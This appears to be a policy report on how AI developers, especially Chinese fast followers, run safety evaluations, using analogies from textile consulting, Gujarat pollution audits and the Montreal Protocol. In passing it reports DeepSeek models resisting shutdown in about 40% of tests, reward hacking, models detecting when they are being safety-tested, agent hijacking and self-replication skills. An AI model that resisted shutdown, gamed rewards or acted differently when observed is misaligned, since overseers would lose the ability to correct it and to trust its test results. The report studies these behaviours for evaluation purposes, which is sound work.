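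The results do not look especially lenient. Concordia AI found a 40% rate of shutdown resistance, close to the 39% that Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek, found for V4.1 Flash. These were different models and perhaps different test designs, so the agreement may be partly luck, but Concordia AI did not hide the problem. A company can also influence an evaluation by choosing which model is tested and when it is tested, even if it leaves the tests alone. DeepSeek chose a model that was already public.

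Paying evaluators can give a developer influence over their work, but it can also give them earlier access to a model. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says that limited access to the inner workings of closed models holds independent researchers back, and that open weights make outside scrutiny easier. Before the weights are public, however, outsiders can test a model only if the developer provides it, so unpaid evaluators like Fangcun usually have to wait for the launch. Outside reviewers examined Hy4 before its weights came out, which shows that Chinese developers can arrange early access.

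Independent testing also limits what the developer learns. DeepSeek had no role in designing, running or interpreting Concordia AI's tests. That makes the results more credible, but DeepSeek's engineers got no practice at testing. They received a list of weaknesses and probably learned little about how to find others. Z.ai's staff may have learned more by working with Concordia AI on a framework, but an adviser who helps write a company's rules is less suited to judge whether those rules are good enough.

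A developer can have its own staff test a model first and an outsider check some of the results. The company then finds out where its team went wrong, for example if the outsider gets a much higher score on the same cyber task. Testing in-house first helps because an outside report that takes months can't keep up with a company that releases several models a year.

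## What shared evaluation tools supply and what they leave out

A developer testing its own model can use free software to run the tests and record the results, along with shared question sets that cover hacking, biology, chemistry and deception. Its staff still have to choose which threat to test for, get the model's best performance, judge whether the score means anything and decide on the release. Young companies have used these tools, but the clearest case of testing changing a fast follower's release is Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights.

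### The tools on offer

AISI published Inspect, its software for testing models, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a series of tasks, scores the answers and logs each step. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research dropped its own software for Inspect, which had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. If specialist evaluators prefer to share this work, a follower has little reason to build its own testing software from scratch.

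Serious testing also needs sandboxes for running untrusted code, a way to manage and check requests to models, and computers that can host the largest open-weight models. AISI's Engineering Playbook explains how the institute handles each of these and links to the code where it is public. The Playbook would probably save a smaller start-up more time than it would save DeepSeek, which already hosts thousands of sandboxes.

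Question and task sets differ in how closely they resemble real harm. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, while CyBench has the model attempt hacking challenges. METR publishes some of its tasks for autonomous agents and keeps others private. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots' answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. It mainly checks whether an answer is acceptable, so it is closer to content-security testing than to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

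Software can also write the test questions. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) argues that most development teams lack safety experts. It presents Aymara AI, a platform that turns a written policy into hostile prompts and grades the answers, though someone still has to write the policy. Contreras helped develop the platform, so the claim that teams need such help is not neutral.

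Open safeguard models screen the inputs and outputs of a larger model. Meta's Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are all free to download. They can protect a website or an API, but not a downloaded copy of a model. Alibaba's contribution shows that a follower can supply shared tools as well as use them.

Developers writing policies can copy METR's sample wording or read the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. Between April and August 2025, the Forum published reports on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. Under the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be deployed or developed further.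 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, after the number more than doubled in 2025.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives developers an outside comparison. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it began by covering 15 developers and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index had risen 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control within a year. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026 and reported in August that the indices had risen severalfold.

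### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company with 80 employees plans to publish a model's weights in a month. It asks three engineers to find out whether the model would help criminals break into computers.

| Step | What shared tools do | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | List common threats | Knowledge of attackers and what stops them |
| Select tasks | Offer ready-made sets | Judgment about whether the tasks fit the threat |
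| Run the model | Almost everything | Computing power and isolated machines |
| Elicit its best performance | Provide a standard agent and repeat attempts | Skill in diagnosing failures and retraining the model |
| Inspect the logs | Record, display and search them | Experience in spotting errors and cheating |
| Compare the result with a threshold | Offer sample limits and other models' scores | A limit set in advance, with a reason for it |
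| Decide | Nothing | Authority to delay or cancel the release |

The engineers choose a criminal with basic programming skills who attacks small companies as their threat. A template would have listed cyberattacks as a risk to consider, but not which attacker to worry about. If they chose a professional hacking group instead, they would need much harder tasks, because such a group gains nothing from help with easy ones.

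They then pick 400 short questions with answers that software can check. A security specialist would ask whether the questions cover the step where this criminal usually fails. If he can already scan a network but can't write a working attack, they will learn very little from 300 questions about scanning.

Inspect can run all 400 without much supervision. Before trusting the output, the engineers should repeat a test with a known result. According to NIST, CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to rule out mistakes in its set-up.

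For elicitation, Inspect has a standard agent that lets the model use a tool, look at the result and try again. CAISI used this agent on V4 Pro with a limit of one million weighted tokens for one set of hacking tasks. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but a determined attacker may use more tokens. The engineers have to judge when more effort would stop helping. Because the weights will be public, they should also try training a copy of the model not to refuse.

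The logs show how the model reached its answers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that Inspect comes with a log viewer, and AISI also offers Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that an AI system can now do harm at any point while it works, not only in its final output. A model might therefore give a correct answer without revealing that it had tried to reach another company's server.

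The model may also have found the answer without solving the problem. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites a paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. If that is right, engineers will have to look for reward hacking in every new model. Software can flag suspicious passages, but someone with security experience has to interpret them.

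Next, the engineers compare the score with a limit. They can borrow another company's limit, but it will mean little unless they use the same tasks and put similar effort into elicitation. The company also has to say what happens when a model exceeds the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. The policies that METR compared do set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient.

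The three engineers can only recommend a delay. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, even an excellent test may have no effect on the launch.

### What a score of 60% leaves open

If the model answers 240 of the 400 questions correctly, the standard error of its 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. If the team repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

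The interval would put the model clearly below a company limit of 70%, but it is too wide to show whether the model is below a limit of 62%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 1,600. Small tests are much less precise. Contreras used 25 prompts per subject, and a score near 50% on that many prompts has a margin of about 20 points either way.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten, each about one piece of software, a single mistake about that software may make all ten answers wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 within groups, the margin grows from about five points to eight.

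A larger problem is that the interval covers only the uncertainty from which questions the team happened to use, not mistakes in the test itself, which might show up in the logs.

| What the engineers find | Score without the affected questions |
|---|---|
| The model refused 60 questions and a broken tool spoiled 20 more, and the software marked all 80 wrong | 240 of 320, or 75% |
| The model had probably seen 100 of the questions in training and got 90 of them right | 150 of 300, or 50% |

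Both corrected scores lie well outside the original interval. With a limit of 70%, the model would have passed when it should have failed, because of the refusals and the broken tool. The 75% is an estimate, because the model may have refused the hardest questions.

Even an accurate score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. It would be far above the experts' score on the virology questions that xAI gave Grok 4, but well below the human level of 79 on a test about DNA and protein sequences in Concordia AI's first monitoring report. Even GPT-5 fell short of that level, with 71.5.

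The score also doesn't show whether the model can complete an attack. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. In late 2025 the best models were good at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could copy itself, or that it would try. A model that answers 60% of the hacking questions may fail at the one step the criminal needs, or it may do that step well and fail at things he can already do.

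Finally, danger depends on how the company releases the model. The Grok 4 card says that a high score means greater capability, "not necessarily increased risk". That is correct, though xAI had an interest in saying so because it had already launched the model. Concordia AI rightly stresses that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in use either. The engineers' 60% might therefore justify selling access with filters and monitoring while holding back the weights, or even publishing the weights if criminals can already download an equally capable model.

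### Whether the tools have changed a release

xAI used mostly shared tools to test Grok 4, including Inspect, WMDP and AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent will carry out malicious tasks. It says that it added narrow filters against biological and chemical weapons because of the model's strong results in those fields. The tests therefore seem to have changed the safeguards. But the card came out after the launch and doesn't say when xAI added the filters, so it is not evidence that a result changed the release itself.

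Z.ai is a better example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai linked the delay of GLM-5.3's weights to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and used the two-week delay for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai still released the weights, so the testing changed the release date and perhaps the safeguards, but not the decision to publish.

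Z.ai had already run CyberGym on GLM-5, but it presented that score only as a measure of ability. The benchmark was available both times, but by August the model's skill, the attention it attracted and what the company was prepared to do with the result had changed. Access to the tool was evidently not enough by itself. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement. The article also quotes an analyst who was worried about the company's losses, so the delay may not have caused the fall.

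Concordia AI's monitoring has had no clear effect on any model release. Its first report found that the cyberattack, biological and chemical risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. The fall came before the report was published, so the monitoring can't have caused it. DeepSeek later commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro, and the monitoring platform may have contributed to that commission by making the consultancy known.

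Free tools have not made publishing safety results routine either. In the SemiAnalysis count that The Indian Express reported, hardly any Chinese releases had published safety results by launch day. Many of the models counted are older than Inspect, but the count ran until September 2026, more than two years after AISI released the software.

### Leaked questions and tests for show

Public test questions tend to end up in training data, even when nobody intends to cheat, because developers collect text from across the web. Testers can check for this by rewording questions or by adding benchmarks the developer did not report, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4.

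Contamination affects capability tests and refusal tests differently. Memorising the answers to a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may cause an unnecessary delay, whereas learning to refuse the questions in a public refusal test makes a model look safer than it is. A developer with little time should therefore worry more about leaked refusal questions.

Well-known tests may also be easier for a model to recognise. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) describes a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, which found that leading Chinese and Western models, including models from DeepSeek and Meta, could detect when they were undergoing safety tests. New private scenarios may help, but they take skill to write.

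A company can also run tests for show, picking an easy public benchmark and publishing a good score without considering what a bad one would have meant. Certificates could encourage this. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies can register to have their models assessed in June and July, after which CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results. An outside assessment is better than a company's unsupported word, but a certificate gives developers a reason to prepare for that particular test. If nobody at a company can say which score would have delayed the launch, the test probably had no influence on the decision.

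### What can't cross borders or go online

WMDP leaves out the most dangerous material because the most informative biological questions are too hazardous to publish. Its questions are therefore safer to share but less like real weapons work.

Refusal tests are easier to share because they don't need to contain the dangerous answers, and they have already revealed large weaknesses. On SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology requests used in Concordia AI's first report, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A developer with no biologists can use such a test to see that its safeguards are weak, but not to measure how much the model's answers would help someone cause harm.

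Open-source software is easy to share between the US and China. CAISI tested a Chinese model with British software that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has also used. Restricted questions, unreleased models and details of new security flaws are much harder to exchange. Colville reports that Z.ai published a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which the company said were already public. Z.ai later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, so a developer may be unable to share its most informative cyber results with a foreign evaluator.

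Governments have done little so far to ease this. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither side mentioned this in its statements afterwards, according to dnoticias.pt. Experts still work together. The steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. They can discuss methods without exchanging hazardous material.

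### Testing without handing over the questions

Tiered access is one way to handle sensitive material. Anyone can use the public questions, developers with good security can apply for harder ones, and a specialist organisation or government keeps the most hazardous ones. The Virology Capabilities Test already works somewhat like this, because its creators keep the full set off the open internet and share it selectively. xAI ran the text questions when it was two years old, so a newer developer can get access, though this may be harder for a Chinese company that Western biosecurity groups don't know.

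A test service can go further by taking access to a developer's model and reporting a score without revealing the questions. MLCommons does part of this with AILuminate. It publishes practice prompts but keeps a separate hidden set for official grades.

The developer can still see the questions if they pass through its own servers. It could promise not to record them, or let the service run the model on the service's machines. The second option requires giving the service unreleased weights, which a closed developer has strong reasons to refuse. A company that plans to publish the weights in two weeks has less to lose, although an early leak could still hurt it. Secure hardware could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the service, but this is harder to set up for very large models.

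Hidden questions also make it harder to learn from a bad result. An engineer who is told only that the model scored 60% can't check the logs for refusals or broken tools. The service could report how often each kind of failure occurred, such as 60 refusals and 20 tool failures, without revealing the questions. It should also limit how often a developer can submit a model, since a company that tries 50 versions can tune the model to the hidden test without seeing it.

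Chinese developers may prefer a domestic testing service, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI could probably run one. Foreign governments might doubt its results, as Chinese companies might doubt CAISI's. To check each other's methods, a Chinese and a Western tester could run the same public questions on the same open-weight model. If their scores differed by 20 points, they would need to find out why before either relied on the other's private tests.

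## Experiments in other industries on supplying missing expertise

The most direct way to test whether AI developers lack expertise would be to give safety help to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. A brief search of the literature found no such trial, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from Indian textile firms, pollution audits in Gujarat and a fund that pays developing countries to protect the ozone layer. Free expert help made the textile firms considerably more productive. In Gujarat, better incentives made auditors more honest without giving them any new skills.

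*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness and privacy as well as safety. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine had participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about Chinese developers. Staff often lacked expertise and training, but they also lacked support from their organisations. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

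Researchers run randomised trials with AI, such as the virology trial with 153 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for such trials, but it covers how AI affects people's performance, not how help affects developers.

A trial with developers would also have very few participants. Suppose researchers helped five of the nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count, and four of those five then published a cyber test, compared with one of the other four. Despite the large difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 17% of the time if the help did nothing. Only a perfect split, with all five helped companies publishing and none of the others, would be convincing.

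### Free consulting for textile firms

For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. According to Bloom and Patnaik's *Management practices and productivity in India* (2018), consultants from a large international company spent a month in each plant, comparing it with a list of 38 practices. They then stayed another four months in the treatment plants to help managers carry out the recommendations. The control plants got only the first month.

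The practices were ordinary, such as recording defects, holding daily factory meetings, writing down operating procedures and setting limits for stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, because quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less stock. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by almost 20 million rupees. Within three years, the firms that had received the full help had also opened more plants.

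Since both groups got the diagnosis, the comparison measures the value of the four months of practical help that followed. An outside evaluation of an AI model resembles the diagnosis, because nobody stays afterwards to help the developer fix the problems. If AI developers are like the textile firms, a grant that pays for an evaluator's report may achieve much less than one that also pays for experienced testers to work alongside the company's staff for a few months.

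According to Bloom and colleagues, the owners had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. They didn't know that other factories used the less common practices, such as daily meetings. They had heard of the simpler practices but didn't believe they would be profitable. When asked about quality control, owners said their quality was as good as that of other local firms.

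AI developers that signed the Seoul or Chinese commitments almost certainly know about safety testing, but they may doubt they need more of it. A follower that compares its model cards with other followers' will find nothing unusual about omitting a biological test. It may also believe its model is too weak to be dangerous, which a competent tester could check within weeks.

The firms also introduced the new practices in other plants they owned, where the consultants had not worked. This is good evidence that the owners had come to value the practices, since nobody was paying them to do this. The same check would work for an AI developer. After experienced testers help it with one model, observers can see whether it tests the next one without being asked. It probably will if it had lacked only the expertise, and probably won't if it had accepted the help for good publicity.

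### What was left after nine years

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the management practices they had adopted. The gap in practices between treatment and control plants was still large, so the help had a lasting effect. But few practices had spread from one firm to another.

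Changes of manager and a lack of directors' time were two of the most common reasons the textile firms dropped a practice. Both would be serious problems for an AI developer with a small safety team. Directors of a company that releases several models a year have little time to check whether staff still follow last year's testing routine. The textile firms also had a reason to keep the practices, which had raised their profits. An AI developer may drop a safety routine sooner if it brings in no money, unless a regulator or a large customer keeps asking for the results.

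Safety testing also needs more upkeep than a factory procedure such as recording defects in cloth, which can stay the same for nine years. A cyber test may become too easy within a year, so a single course of training would go out of date even at a company that kept all its staff.

### Auditors who had the skills already

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. When independent engineers repeated the readings, they found that 29% of the audit readings falsely put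 a pollutant below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because very low ones would have looked suspicious.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They changed the system in four ways for about half of the plants, chosen at random. The right-hand column gives a possible equivalent of each change for AI evaluation.

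| Change in Gujarat | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random | A regulator assigns evaluators to developers |
| A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees | Developers pay into a fund, which pays the evaluators |
| Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning | A second evaluator repeats a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model |
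| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators earn more if the repeated tests confirm their results |

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so they already knew how to measure pollution. Training the auditors would probably have achieved very little, though someone who had seen only the false reports might have recommended it.

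Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because plants released less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this drop, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and they also risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit.

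Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than the cleaning. The results fit that prediction well. They also suggest that the dirtiest plants already had the means to pollute less, since the experiment did not train them or pay for equipment. That inference is not quite certain, because auditors also recommend pollution controls, and an auditor who has actually measured the pollution may give better advice.

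The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treated plant got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Adopting only some of the changes may therefore achieve less. DeepSeek, for example, agreed on Concordia AI's fee in advance but chose its own evaluator.

Checking results would be harder for AI than for waste water, where competent engineers who sample the same water should get similar readings. Two evaluation teams may get very different scores from the same model, even if both are competent, if one is better at elicitation. Under a bonus scheme like Gujarat's, an evaluator that found a dangerous ability the second team missed would look inaccurate and could lose money for doing better work. The second team would therefore have to examine the first team's logs before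 anyone decided which score was right.

Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult, at least for biology, because few organisations can run the most sensitive tests and Chinese developers may not accept Western evaluators. A regulator could still choose at random from a list that both sides had approved.

The larger difference is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory and a bad result could get a plant closed. Even so, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. Especially dirty plants under the old rules seem to have been less likely to submit. An AI developer that commissions its evaluations voluntarily can avoid a strict evaluator much more easily. If evaluators became more honest and nothing else changed, the developers with the most worrying models might stop hiring them.

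### A fund for poorer countries, with trade restrictions alongside

The Montreal Protocol combines help with pressure. Many of the developing countries that failed to report their use of ozone-depleting chemicals needed technical help, and the treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to meet their obligations. According to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*, the members agreed at their 35th meeting to give the fund just under $1 billion, its largest amount up to then. In July 2026, UNEP circulated estimates that the fund would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. The members were due to negotiate the new amount that November, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

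The Protocol also restricts its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A developing country that joined therefore became eligible for money and escaped the restrictions at the same time. If it later cut its use of the chemicals, its record can't show whether the money or the threat to its trade was responsible. Nobody randomly gave some countries only the money and others only the restrictions.

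Comparing countries that joined early with those that joined late doesn't solve this, because one country's decision can affect another's. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* uses Protocol ratification dates to estimate how members and non-members speed up or delay each other's decisions. Trade restrictions probably hurt a country more as more of its trading partners join, so a late joiner may be responding to stronger pressure even if the Fund offers it the same help.

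The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. *Who will win the ozone game?* uses game theory to work out when payments and sanctions together can keep countries cooperating. It argues that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable, but it does not measure what the Fund achieved.

Even a reliable estimate of the Fund's effect would not show what caused earlier failures. The Fund pays for changes as well as advice, so it could also lead to change where a government had the knowledge but did not want to spend its own money.

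An AI version might pay for a new developer's first evaluations and keep untested models out of a large market. The market rule would work best for companies that sell access to their models. It could stop a cloud company from hosting untested open weights, but not someone abroad from downloading them. American export controls on chips are a poor substitute because they apply to a Chinese developer no matter how much safety work it does.

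### Who gains from safety work

Free advice worked in the textile experiment partly because the owners kept the gains, so an owner who learned how to earn more needed no further reason to act. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Most of those benefits presumably went to people who lived near the plants or used the water, so showing a plant owner these figures would have given him little financial reason to clean up.

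Much of the benefit of AI safety work also goes to people other than the developer. As an invented example, suppose testing a model prevents an average of $20m in harm, of which the developer would bear only 2%, or $0.4m, through lost customers and lawsuits. As in the earlier illustration, the testing itself costs $0.7m and the delay costs either $0.3m or $3.0m.

| What outsiders do | Developer's net gain from testing, one day's delay | Developer's net gain from testing, ten days' delay |
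|---|---|---|
| Give free advice | −$0.6m | −$3.3m |
| Run the tests for free | +$0.1m | −$2.6m |
| Make the developer pay for 20% of the harm, with no help | +$3.0m | +$0.3m |

Testing is worth far more than it costs in every case, but the developer would lose money by testing even if it got free advice and believed all of it. Free tests are enough only if the delay is short. Making the developer pay for a fifth of the harm works in both columns, but only if the developer has people who can run a sound test. Otherwise it may produce paperwork or a poor test, so a penalty would work better together with practical help.

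The example assumes that developers care only about money, which isn't true of all of them. Z.ai, for instance, accepted a two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Managers who are willing to bear a modest loss to avoid hurting people may really be held back by a lack of expertise, and free advice could help them a great deal.

The share of the benefit that a developer keeps also varies from one test to another. If someone hijacks an AI agent, as CAISI's testers did with DeepSeek's R1, the victim is often the paying customer, so a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to fix the weakness. Free help with this could work much as it did in the textile firms. Testing whether a model helps with pathogens mainly protects strangers, and most customers would never notice whether the developer had done it. Free advice may therefore achieve the least on pathogen testing, even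 though that is where newer developers most need outside experts.

Bloom and Patnaik explain that high tariffs and a lack of outside finance protected badly managed textile firms from competitors that might have driven them out of business. In AI, competition could instead discourage testing, because developers already compete fiercely and one that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Free advice to a single company can't remove that disadvantage, but a rule requiring every developer to test before release would remove much of it.
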